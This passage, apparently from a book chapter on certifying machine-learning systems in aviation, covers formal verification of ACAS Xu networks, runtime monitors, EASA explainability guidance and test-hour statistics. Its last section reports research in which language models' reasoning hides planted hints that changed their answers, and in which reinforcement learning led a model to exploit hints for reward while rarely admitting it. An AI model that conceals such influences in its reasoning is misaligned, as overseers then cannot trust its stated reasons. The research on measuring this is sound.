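Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs with two cases each, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number. The Reluplex solver avoids checking nearly all of them. It lets a unit temporarily break the ReLU rule and splits it into two cases only after five attempts at repair. Each split also narrows the range of other units, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the units settled the rest. They prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

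### What Reluplex proved, and at what cost

Some of the ten properties apply to nearly all the networks and others to just one, which makes 171 checks in all.

| Property | Checks | Proved | Violated | Ran out of time | Hours of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
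| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead and flying away more slowly than the ownship: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5–10. Suitable advice in one region, for one network each | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Katz and colleagues proved 130 of the 171, and the checks with reported times took about ten days of computing. The violation in the last row was a real fault. When the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should either repeat that advisory or output "clear of conflict", but the solver found an input for which it did neither. The network's output differed from the lookup table's there, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

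The proof did not require anyone to know why a network preferred one advisory to another. The solver used every weight, but only as a coefficient in an equation. Its result covers a whole region of inputs, while a saliency map covers a single input. Faithfulness is not in question either, because the proof concerns the network itself rather than a simplified account of it. The main reservation is that Reluplex rounds numbers as it calculates, and Katz and colleagues state that their precautions against rounding errors do not fully guarantee the results.

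### How far verification has come by 2026

Since 2020, researchers have compared such tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. The problems still include the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with 186 checks and an average time limit of 116 seconds per check. Reluplex had taken an average of about 2.7 hours per proof of the first property.

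The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. But the properties tested on it are much narrower than those for ACAS Xu. They concern whether small changes to pixels, from a single pixel up to all 150,528 numbers in the picture, can change the label. One set of problems tests the same kind of property on two vision transformers, a newer kind of image network. These have at most 76,000 parameters because the designers made them shallow and narrow to ease verification. Some problems about controlling a moving machine use even smaller networks. One, on the stability of a simulated quadrotor drone, uses a network with 275 parameters. Both competition reports still call neural network verification an open problem.

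Verification tools can fail on harder problems even when the networks are small. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) presents a method for bounding the probability of a violation, rather than determining only whether one exists. The method produced bounds for the ACAS Xu networks it was tested on, but one of the two methods it was compared with ran out of time on all of them.

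A certifier also has to ask whether the proving tool is correct. Developers built vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The competition gives 10 points for a right answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one, so second place is good evidence that vibecheck works, though not proof. Ladner and colleagues also had to tighten the rules for counterexamples, because rounding can decide whether a borderline input counts as a violation. In 2017, Katz and colleagues had suggested a better remedy, which is to have the solver produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

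### Correct advice at every step, and still a collision

The third property shows that a proof about one decision may establish little about a whole flight. The two aircraft in its region are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet a second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time a strong turn moves the ownship about 20 feet sideways, but a near mid-air collision means passing within 500 feet horizontally at the same height. A network can therefore satisfy the property on every input and still allow the collision, because the turn that would have prevented it had to begin much earlier.

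A network could also satisfy the property by alternating between strong left and strong right every second. It would never output "clear of conflict", but the ownship would fly almost straight. Each advisory affects where the aircraft will be a second later and which of the 45 networks produces the next advisory. As with the game-playing agents, whether one action is good depends on the actions that follow. Researchers call a property of a single run of the network "open-loop" and a property of the network and the moving aircraft together "closed-loop".

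Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the closed-loop property that matters most, which is that the aircraft do not collide. They made the task as easy as they could for the system. The sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory at once, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. Their method works backwards from collisions:

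1. Divide all possible near mid-air collisions into small groups by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. The first attempt used 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier situations to a grid and run the networks on each grid point. Keep only the points where the network would give the advisory that leads to the collision.
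4. Repeat from the points that remain. If none are left, that group is safe. If the search reaches a distance beyond 60,760 feet, where the system first becomes active, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

The search usually found such paths in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then ran the original networks, without rounding, from the same starting points, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, a fast intruder approached a slow ownship. The network ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but it was too late, so a longer range might solve the problem. In a more worrying case, the intruder was catching up from behind, and the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back.

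The researchers could prove safety only under narrower conditions. The proof applies to a version of the system that rounds its inputs, not to the original, and assumes the ownship is flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second. It covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. At an ownship speed of 964 feet a second, the researchers again found a collision with the original networks.

Random testing would have missed many of these paths. With both aircraft at the same height, batches of 1.5 million random simulations produced an average of 17 collisions each, mostly with a very slow ownship and a very fast intruder. When the aircraft started at different heights, the average was 0.07, about one collision in every 14 batches. Bak and Tran also point out that such systems are usually judged by comparing the number of near collisions with and without them, and that a system can do well on this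 measure even if it causes some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

These were early prototype networks, so the result does not show that any later version of ACAS Xu is unsafe. The collisions also do not contradict the earlier proofs.

### A monitor that can overrule the network

Another approach is to leave the network unproven and put a short, trusted program, called a runtime monitor, between it and the aircraft. The monitor checks each advisory and replaces any that would be dangerous. It needs no model of how the network works, though a good deal of knowledge about flying must be built into it.

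Suppose, using invented figures, that two aircraft approach head-on at 700 feet a second each, and that the monitor's emergency action is a strong turn. The ownship needs about 5.3 seconds of turning to open a gap of 500 feet. The aircraft come about 7,400 feet closer in that time, so the monitor must intervene before they are that close. If the ownship takes six seconds to start turning, the limit rises to about 15,800 feet. If the intruder turns to the same side, the gap may never open, however early the ownship turns.

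The monitor therefore needs reliable measurements of position and speed, a model of how the aircraft responds, a limit on what the intruder may do, and an emergency action that works within those assumptions. It must also ensure that every advisory it allows leaves the emergency action available a second later. The third property lacks this last condition. If the emergency action is available now and every permitted advisory keeps it available, it will always be available, so checking one decision at a time is enough for the whole flight.

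*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies the same principle before the flight, to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. Earlier researchers worked out from the equations of motion which advisories are safe in which situations. If a solver proves that the network always stays within these limits, the safety guarantee holds for an unlimited time, and nobody has to analyse the network and the aircraft's motion together. The limits could also serve as rules for a monitor.

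A monitor with very cautious assumptions will overrule the network so often that the network has little effect. If the monitor and the network depend on the same faulty sensor, both will be wrong. But a monitor can show the operator an accurate reason for intervening, such as "distance below 7,400 feet", because its rule is short enough to state in full.

### Someone still has to choose the properties

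A proof covers only what somebody thought to write down. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) describes three requirements that the American aviation authority has proposed for airborne systems. The specification must capture what people want (intent), the system must meet the specification (correctness), and anything the system does beyond the specification must be harmless (acceptability). Reluplex provides evidence of correctness, but it cannot show that ten properties are enough to capture the intent or that any other behavior is harmless.

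In their 2021 survey *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, some of them Airbus engineers, treat provability and explainability as separate kinds of support for certification. They expect explanations to matter because engineers can't trace a network's parameters back to written requirements the way they can trace ordinary code.

In two cases in the ACAS Xu work, understanding the networks' behaviour improved the list of properties, or could have. In the first, 35 of 36 networks violated the second property, and examination showed that the property was at fault. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The researchers judged this acceptable. They needed to know the reason for the behaviour to tell whether the fault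 was in the property or in the 35 networks.

The second example comes from a collision that Bak and Tran found at the end of a 159-second flight. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. Both numbers mean "directly behind", but they are opposite ends of the network's input scale. Bak and Tran call this jump a strong candidate for the cause, though they did not retrain the network to confirm it. The jump suggests adding a property to the original ten, that both ends of the scale should produce the same advisory. This property compares two runs of the same network, which the competition's older file format could not express but the format introduced in 2026 can.

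So the reply is right that proofs need help from people who understand the system. It gives less support to explanation methods such as saliency maps, since neither discovery came from one. In both cases the solver or the search found a specific failure, and someone then worked out the reason. That order makes sense for a certifier too, because explanations have been of little use to people who did not know what to look for, and a counterexample shows them where to look.

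It was also easier to prove properties of the ACAS Xu networks because their inputs include quantities such as distance and speed, which an engineer can use to define a danger exactly. Nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a wolf. One could try to prove that small changes to the pixels never change the husky classifier's answer from "wolf" to "husky", but a classifier that reliably detected snow would pass that test. An explanation that highlighted the snow would still be better evidence of what was wrong.

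## What European aviation guidance asks a certifier to see

An aviation authority has to accept the evidence that a new system is safe before pilots or controllers can rely on it. Since 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working out what that evidence should be for machine learning. Its most detailed finished guidance, Concept Paper Issue 2 (2024), has 283 pages and includes 19 objectives on explainability. The guidance isn't binding, but companies can use it to prepare an application, and EASA is basing its future rules on it.

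### From requirement to line of code

Developers of conventional aircraft software follow a standard called DO-178C in America and ED-12C in Europe. They turn what the aircraft must do into software requirements, then into more detailed requirements, and finally into code. They must be able to trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, and every piece of code back to a requirement.

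Take an invented program that has to raise an alert if another aircraft will come within 5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet during the next 120 seconds. The code could be a single line:

if distance < 5 and height < 1000 and time < 120, then alert.

Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code those tests run. Suppose a programmer accidentally left in another line, which cancels the alert for any aircraft whose call sign begins with "TEST". No requirement leads to that line, and no test triggers it, so it shows up as code that never ran. The developer must then remove it or justify it. This is how conventional certification finds unintended functions, which are things the software does that nobody asked for.

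The depth of checking depends on the worst effect a failure could have. In airworthiness, level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous effects, C for major ones and D for minor ones. At level A, tests must also show that each condition can change the result by itself. The alert line has three conditions and needs four such tests. All three conditions are true in one test, and a different one is false in each of the others.

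### Why nobody can trace a weight

The program that runs a neural network is short. It multiplies, adds and turns negative sums into zero, and each operation is easy to trace to a requirement. But the system's behavior depends on weights set during training. If one of the 8,320 parameters in the learned air traffic agent is −0.23, no requirement explains why it isn't −0.21.

Measuring which code the tests have run doesn't help either. A network performs the same operations on every input, so a single test runs practically all of the code. A rule such as "call it a wolf if there is snow" can be spread through the weights, where a tester can't find it by looking for lines that haven't run.

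Requirements are also hard to write, because nobody can specify in pixels what a runway looks like. Engineers supply examples instead, and these partly serve as the requirements. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) notes that a learned system's behaviour may be hard to describe fully by breaking requirements down.

An engineer can trace even a very large set of values if each one follows from a stated formula. The original collision avoidance table had 600 million entries, and nobody chose those one by one either, but an engineer can pick any entry and recalculate it. No such formula specifies what an individual weight in a neural network should be.

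### Six levels of authority

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they decide and do without a person.

| Level | Who decides and acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The person, with better information | A display that points out other traffic |
| 1B | The person, with help in choosing | Advice on where to divert a flight |
| 2A | The system can act within a fixed division of tasks, and the person oversees it and can override it | Detecting and resolving conflicts between aircraft |
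| 2B | The same, but person and system share a goal and can change the division of tasks as they go | A virtual co-pilot for a single pilot |
| 3A | The system acts, and the person steps in only when needed | One person on the ground managing several drones |
| 3B | The system acts alone | A fully autonomous flight |

Issue 2 has objectives only for levels 1 and 2. In the Project Bluebird scenario, an agent proposes turns to a controller, who then decides and speaks to the pilot. Such an agent would fit level 1B.

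EASA expects the people who build, approve or investigate a system to need explanations at every level. What the operator needs depends on the level. At 1A, EASA considers the existing rules on cockpit and display design sufficient. From 1B to 3A, the operator needs explanations suited to the task. At 3B, there is no operator.

A second scale measures how much harm a failure could do. For now, EASA will not accept a system trained on labelled examples if its learned part needs level A or B, or either of the two strictest levels on the separate scale for air traffic software. For systems that learn from unlabelled data, it will accept only the least critical uses. Issue 2 leaves reinforcement learning to a later edition.

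### Learning assurance

EASA replaces part of the trace with learning assurance, which shifts the focus from the code to the data and the training. Learning assurance is planned, systematic work to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on data it was not trained on.

The applicant first defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the learned part has to work. For a camera that recognises runways, these could include the aircraft's height, the visibility and the time of day. The applicant then collects data to cover that domain, trains the model, tests it, converts it to run on the aircraft's computer and tests it again. A last step, which EASA calls "verification of verification", checks that all this testing was complete.

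One item in that last step is that the tests cover all pairs of the domain's parameters. Suppose there are seven parameters and each has three ranges, such as good, moderate and poor visibility. That makes 2,187 possible combinations but only 189 pairs of ranges. Eighteen well-chosen tests can cover every pair. But there are 945 ways to combine ranges of three parameters, and each test covers 35 of them, so 18 tests cover at most 630 and leave at least a third untested. A model that fails only when poor visibility, dusk and a wet runway occur together could pass. Applicants would run far more than 18 tests, but covering every pair is still a much weaker guarantee than running every line of code.

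EASA calls learning assurance a prerequisite for explainability, because explaining a model is of little practical use if nobody has shown that the model works. It also admits that learning assurance may not make the inner workings of a complex model transparent enough, and the explainability objectives are meant to address this.

### What engineers, certifiers and investigators should get

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. It distinguishes development explainability, which is for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, from operational explainability, which is for the people who use the system. Nine objectives concern development explainability.

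| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List everyone other than the end users who needs explanations, with their roles and expertise |
| EXP-02 | Work out what each of these groups needs explained |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods that meet those needs |
| EXP-04 | Give an indication of confidence in the output, based on measurement or an estimate of uncertainty |
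| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the design domain |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within the performance limits |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays at the specified level |
| EXP-08 | Record the results of this monitoring |
| EXP-09 | Record the operational data that people will need to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, and provide a way to retrieve it |

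Only the first three concern explanations in the usual sense. For EXP-03, EASA distinguishes methods that explain the whole model from methods that explain one output. It suggests explaining a whole image network with pictures of the patterns that parts of the network respond to, and explaining one output with saliency maps and local approximation, the family that LIME belongs to. EASA calls the list illustrative and notes that it applies mainly to computer vision. The list doesn't include reward bars, causal chains or other methods for sequences of actions.

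Meeting the monitoring objectives would reveal some problems that a saliency map cannot. EXP-05 covers the distribution of inputs as well as their range, so monitoring should detect a slow drift away from the training data even if every input is within limits. Monitoring confidence is less reliable, because a classifier that relies on snow may be highly confident that a husky in snow is a wolf, and an alarm set for low confidence would not go off.

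EXP-09 may be the most useful of the nine after an accident. The records should let an investigator reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs, and on an aircraft they should be stored in a memory unit that survives a crash. Recording has to start automatically, no later than the system does. With the inputs and the exact version of the network, an investigator can run the network again, change the other aircraft's position and see whether the advice changes, without relying on any explanation produced during the flight. If the network has a memory, the investigator can rebuild it from the complete series of inputs. If a policy draws its actions at random, as the CoinRun agent did, the investigator also needs a record of the draws.

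A certifier also has to judge changes. EXP-03 applies again when an approved model moves to another airport or control centre, or when the developer changes the software used to build it. When only the computer that runs the model changes, EASA expects the existing evidence for EXP-03 to remain valid. The objectives on monitoring and recording apply after every kind of change. Repeating EXP-03 after a change of development software is sensible if the change involves retraining, because retraining can produce an equally accurate model that relies on different cues.

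### What operators should get

The other ten objectives are for operators.

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Work out which outputs need an explanation |
| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously |
| EXP-12 | Make them relevant, so that the user can judge whether a decision or action is appropriate |
| EXP-13 | Choose the level of detail to suit the task, the situation, the user's expertise and her trust in the system |
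| EXP-14 | Let the user adjust the detail, if the system can be customised |
| EXP-15 | Decide when explanations appear, given how urgent the situation is |
| EXP-16 | Provide an explanation or more detail on request |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that each explanation is valid |
| EXP-18 | Train users to respond when monitoring shows unusual inputs or low confidence |
| EXP-19 | Inform users of unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act |

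EXP-12 deals with the operator's decision whether to accept a proposal. EASA suggests that an explanation could include the goal, the circumstances that mattered, any trade-off, and the sources of the data. For a proposed turn, that might be "to keep A and B 5 nautical miles apart; B is converging from the left; the turn delays A by one minute; positions from radar". A controller can check most of this herself. EASA also suggests including the steps of the system's reasoning or the weight it gave to each factor. That is much harder for a neural network, because this information would have to come from an attribution method whose faithfulness someone has tested.

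EASA recognises that an explanation may not help during an urgent event and can come afterwards. It counts what users learn in training as "latent" explainability, which they can draw on when they have no time to read an explanation. It also advises informing the crew before the system does something that affects the flight, such as lowering the landing gear.

The guidance is weaker on trust. EASA says one purpose of operational explanations is to build trust, and under EXP-13 it reasons that a user who trusts the system may accept less detail. But users who trust a system too much have the most need for detail they can check. In most experiments on reliance, explanations made people accept more advice whether or not it was right, so a rise in trust is not evidence of a better explanation. EASA does say that an explanation warning of a malfunction should not increase trust.

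EASA devotes one sentence to validity, the property closest to faithfulness. It suggests ways to meet the objectives on clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but none for EXP-17, the validity objective. An applicant could therefore have a carefully designed and tested display but very little evidence that its content matches what the network computes. A certifier could ask for a test of this, such as changing the position of the aircraft that an explanation cites and checking that the advice changes.

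### Does explainability show that nothing unintended is there?

Issue 2 briefly notes in its "verification of verification" step, with reference to EXP-02 and EXP-03, that development explainability also strengthens the evidence that the system has no unintended function. The suggested purposes for EXP-02 are similar: to strengthen the link between input and output, to detect remaining bias, and to help show that there are no unintended behaviours.

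This gives explanations part of the job that tracing does for ordinary code, but they are less suited to it. Tracing covers all of the code, so it finds any line without a requirement, while a saliency map covers only one input. A map can lead a developer to an unintended function, as with the source tag on the horse pictures, but even a hundred normal-looking maps don't rule one out.

EASA's wording is cautious, since "reinforces" implies that the main evidence comes from elsewhere. But EXP-03 only requires an applicant to identify and document the chosen method, not to show that it can find a flaw. A certifier could ask the developer to train several copies of the model, some with a planted flaw, and see how many of the flawed copies reviewers identify without being told which they are. The test could follow the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues with dog-breed classifiers.

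EASA's framework has four parts, and one of them, safety risk mitigation, exists because applicants may not always be able to open the "black box" far enough to meet the other objectives. They must then limit the remaining risk in other ways. A monitor that can overrule the network would be one way to do this.

### Rules still in draft

EASA's terms of reference for the binding rules, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 2. EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA says it sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules of each aviation domain. In May 2026, the newest entry in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* concerned aerodromes.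 EASA's September 2026 conference paper lists the November proposal among the agency's recent work but does not mention a second proposal or an adopted rule.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes an objection from the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots. The association wants people to remain the only decision-makers and warns against rules that could be read as giving AI operational authority. On that view, level 1 would be acceptable, level 3 would not, and level 2 would be doubtful wherever the system acts before a person has decided.

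On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 3 and invited comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge) and level 3 systems. The additions matter for learned policies because Issue 2 largely treated explanation as a matter of single outputs. None of Issue 2's 19 objectives covers what a series of actions is expected to lead to, or whether the agent has learned the goal its designers intended. To cover the CoinRun failure, an objective would have to require tests that separate the intended goal from whatever usually accompanies it.

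An unsigned blog post on the opening chapters, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that Proposed Issue 3 keeps the division between development and operational explainability. According to the post, EASA treats the declared domain as a "proxy" for traceability. The applicant shows that an output occurred in conditions the system was built for, instead of linking it to a rule. If that account is right, the proxy is weak for policies. A domain for CoinRun that listed obstacles, enemies and layouts, but not the coin's position, would include every level on which the agent ran past the coin.

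The post also describes "delegated oversight" for level 3, in which an independent system does the monitoring instead of a person. A certifier would have to check that system too, which is easier if its rules are short.

Industry is writing its own standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. As of June 2026, publication was planned for the end of the year, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a slide deck from the ELISA project on Linux in safety-critical systems.

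It is not clear whether any machine-learning system has been certified under this guidance. EASA's May 2023 roadmap said that its first two concept papers were already in use in certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements an authority writes for one product when the ordinary rules don't cover it. Using the guidance in a project doesn't mean the product was approved. In September 2026, EASA still described AI as being explored for helping aircrew and controllers, and named no certified system.

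The proposal is based on two articles of the AI Act. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 14 requires that people can oversee such systems effectively, which includes being aware of the tendency to over-rely on them and being able to override or stop them. Neither article prescribes an explanation method. They affect aviation through EASA's own rules, which must take them into account.

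On 16 June 2026 the European Parliament voted to amend the AI Act and the EU's basic aviation law. The Council of the EU's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces the resolution. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the amendment moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk AI.

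### What 300,000 hours without a failure would show

Suppose a developer wants to show by testing alone that a system fails less than once in 100,000 hours. For large aeroplanes, regulators associate roughly this rate with "major" failures, the most severe kind for which EASA will currently accept a learned component.

If the system fails with probability p in any hour, and the hours are independent, the probability of n hours without a failure is

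(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

The developer needs n to be so large that a system no better than p would get through without a failure at most 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = 3.0, so

n ≈ 3/p.

For p = 1/100,000, that is 300,000 hours, or 34 years of continuous running. A hundred simulators running at normal speed would need 125 days. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 474,000 hours. For catastrophic failures, where the usual limit is one in a billion flight hours, it would take 3 billion hours. No test programme can run that long, which is one reason why aviation controls how developers write software instead of relying on tests of the finished product.

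The calculation holds only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose an agent advises controllers, and every pilot in its simulator starts a turn at once. In live traffic, a pilot responds late in one hour out of 1,000, and the agent then gives dangerous advice one time in ten. Its real failure rate is 1 in 10,000 hours, ten times the limit, but it can complete 300,000 simulated hours without a failure. If the simulator had included late responses at the real rate, about 300 of those hours would have contained one, and the developer should have seen about 30 failures.

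An explanation could help here by showing that the 300,000 simulated hours are poor evidence about live traffic. An engineer might find that the agent's advice depends heavily on the time since its last instruction, as if every aircraft had finished its turn by then. She might then check the simulator and notice that its pilots are never late in carrying out instructions.

It has not shown how often real pilots respond late or how often the agent then fails, so she still needs realistic trials to find out. If the developers retrain the agent to correct the fault, retraining produces a different network, and the count starts again from zero.

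One could object that a good explanation should count for something even when it reveals no problem. In principle it does. Suppose that the engineers think it equally likely that the agent is sound and never fails, or that it has a flaw that makes it fail once in 10,000 hours. They want to reduce the probability of a flaw to 5%. Reviewers study the explanations first and find nothing wrong. If explanations reveal a share s of such flaws and never raise a false alarm, the odds of a flaw after n clean hours are

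(1 − s) · e^(−n/10,000),

and these have to fall to 1 in 19.

| Share of flaws that explanations reveal | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| None | 29,400 |
| 20% | 27,200 |
| 90% | 6,400 |

An explanation method that reveals nine flaws in ten would save most of the testing, while one that reveals two in ten would save hardly any. The certifier therefore needs to know s, the share of flaws the method reveals, and only an experiment with planted flaws can measure it. The remaining test hours must still resemble real use.

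### Explanation, validation or a readable model

Researchers disagree about how much of a safety case should rest on explanations. McDermid and colleagues give explanations a supporting but growing role, alongside testing and the human justification of design choices.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) are much more sceptical in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argue that a heat map on an X-ray shows which part of the image influenced the model's output but not which feature there mattered, so the doctor assumes whatever seems reasonable to her. They prefer thorough validation on different groups of patients, and point out that doctors prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands because trials have shown that they work. They still see a use for explanations in developing and auditing models.

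Their preference is well founded where errors are common enough to count. If a diagnostic tool is wrong for 5% of patients, a sample of about 1,800 is enough to measure that rate to within one percentage point. Failures in aviation are thousands of times rarer, so validation takes longer, and an unnoticed difference between trials and real use does more damage. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that outside data used for validation can share the flaw it is meant to expose. These are reasons to look for broken assumptions by other means, including explanations, but not to show explanations to operators, the practice Ghassemi and colleagues criticise most.

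Rudin would avoid the problem by using a model that people can read. For a certifier, this would restore the conventional trace, an advantage that the debate in medicine tends to overlook. A certifier could trace each rule of a readable policy to a requirement, and a rule without one would stand out like the line about "TEST" call signs. But the policy must be short enough to read, and a decision tree with 384 questions is not. Rudin's evidence on accuracy also doesn't come from systems that act. Readable rules can still be wrong, and Hawk, the rule-based air traffic agent, still hasn't passed the Safety part of the trainee course.

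## Language-model agents that give their reasons in words

A language-model agent seems readable in another way, because it writes its reasons in ordinary sentences before it acts. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and many treat it as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built chains of thought into a model or dataset also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so.

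### Reasoning before an action and an account after it

A language model is a neural network that reads text and outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. To make an agent, developers connect the model to tools, such as a program that runs commands. The model writes some reasoning and then a command, the tool runs the command, and software adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The agent is therefore a sequential decision-making system. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next command, and each command changes what comes afterwards.

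If s is the text so far, z the reasoning and a the action, the model produces them in this order:

z ~ p(z | s), then a ~ p(a | s, z),

where "~" means "drawn at random with these probabilities". The reasoning can influence the action, because the network reads z before it produces a. But the network also reads s again, so something in s can affect the action without ever appearing in the reasoning.

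An explanation given after an action is less closely linked to it. If someone asks the agent why it ran a command, the model writes a new text, which cannot have influenced the command. The model works mostly from the record, much as another reader would, so it can give a sensible reason that fits the record but isn't why the agent acted.

Earlier reasoning may not be faithful either. One test is to change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites experiments that cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites one finding that models settle on an answer before they generate any reasoning, and another that reasoning steps stop influencing the answer about 70–85% of the way through.

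### The hint test

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether the reasoning mentions an influence that the researchers already know about. Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
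3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to the one in the hint.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the kept cases in which it does.

Suppose a model answers C to a physics question. The researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor of physics believes the answer is B, and the model answers B. The researcher counts the case as faithful if the model's stated reasoning gives weight to the professor's opinion, and as unfaithful if it presents a calculation that arrives at B and leaves the professor out. If the model had instead answered C again or switched to D, the researcher would drop the case.

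Young reports that Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In 2026, Young found rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and an overall rate of 69.7% across all models. Larger models did not do clearly better than smaller ones.

The table gives Young's results for five kinds of hint, each used in 5,976 runs. The first and last columns are calculated from the published counts.

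| Hint | Answers that changed to match it | Changes that the reasoning acknowledged | Unacknowledged changes, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor believes the answer is B | 34.0% | 53.9% | 15.7% |
| The model chose B in an earlier conversation | 10.9% | 35.5% | 7.0% |
| Data attached to the question lists B as the answer | 25.6% | 69.9% | 7.7% |
| The automatic grader expects B | 47.3% | 77.7% | 10.6% |
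| Someone found B by unauthorised access to the answer key | 54.1% | 79.4% | 11.1% |

The earlier-conversation hint was acknowledged least often in the reasoning, but the professor hint caused more than twice as many unacknowledged changes because it changed many more answers. For a certifier, the unacknowledged changes in the last column matter more than the faithfulness rate.

The rates also depend heavily on the testing method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in 2025 and 74.8% in Young's version. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition made a large difference even on the same cases. A method that began by searching for keywords counted 97.3% of the professor cases as faithful, while a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint counted 53.9%. Reasoning can mention the professor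 and still present the answer as the result of a calculation. Comparing hints is therefore more informative than any single rate.

Models mention some influences in their reasoning much less often than others. Young cites a test on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often to earn reward, the model mentioned this in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. That finding is worrying for agents because developers often train them by rewarding outcomes.

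### The hint and the snow

The hint has the same role as the snow in the husky experiment. In both cases, researchers add a cue that shouldn't decide the answer, and they know it did because the answer changes with the cue. But the husky classifier had learned to rely on snow from its training pictures, whereas a hint appears in one question, so researchers can learn little from it about what the model relies on elsewhere.

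LIME derived its highlights from how the classifier responded to altered pictures, whereas a chain of thought is more of the model's own output. In the hint test, researchers detect the hint's influence by comparing the model's answers with and without it, then check whether a reader could have learned of that influence from the reasoning alone.

The hint test is therefore one of the few direct measurements of how many planted influences a kind of explanation reveals. It doesn't measure false alarms, in which the reasoning attributes the answer to a hint that didn't affect it. A rate measured with hints in exam questions also doesn't apply to an agent that diverts flights. A certifier would want a test with cues from the intended use, such as a note in the flight plan that favours one airport for a bad reason.

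Users may learn even less, because they often see only the final answer. In a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but part of the gap may simply arise because the prompt asked for exactly one answer and not for an explanation. An operator who reads a fluent justification in the final answer can easily miss an influence that a developer could find in the reasoning. Persuasive reasons also tend to make people accept advice even when it is wrong.

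### When a task cannot be done without the reasoning

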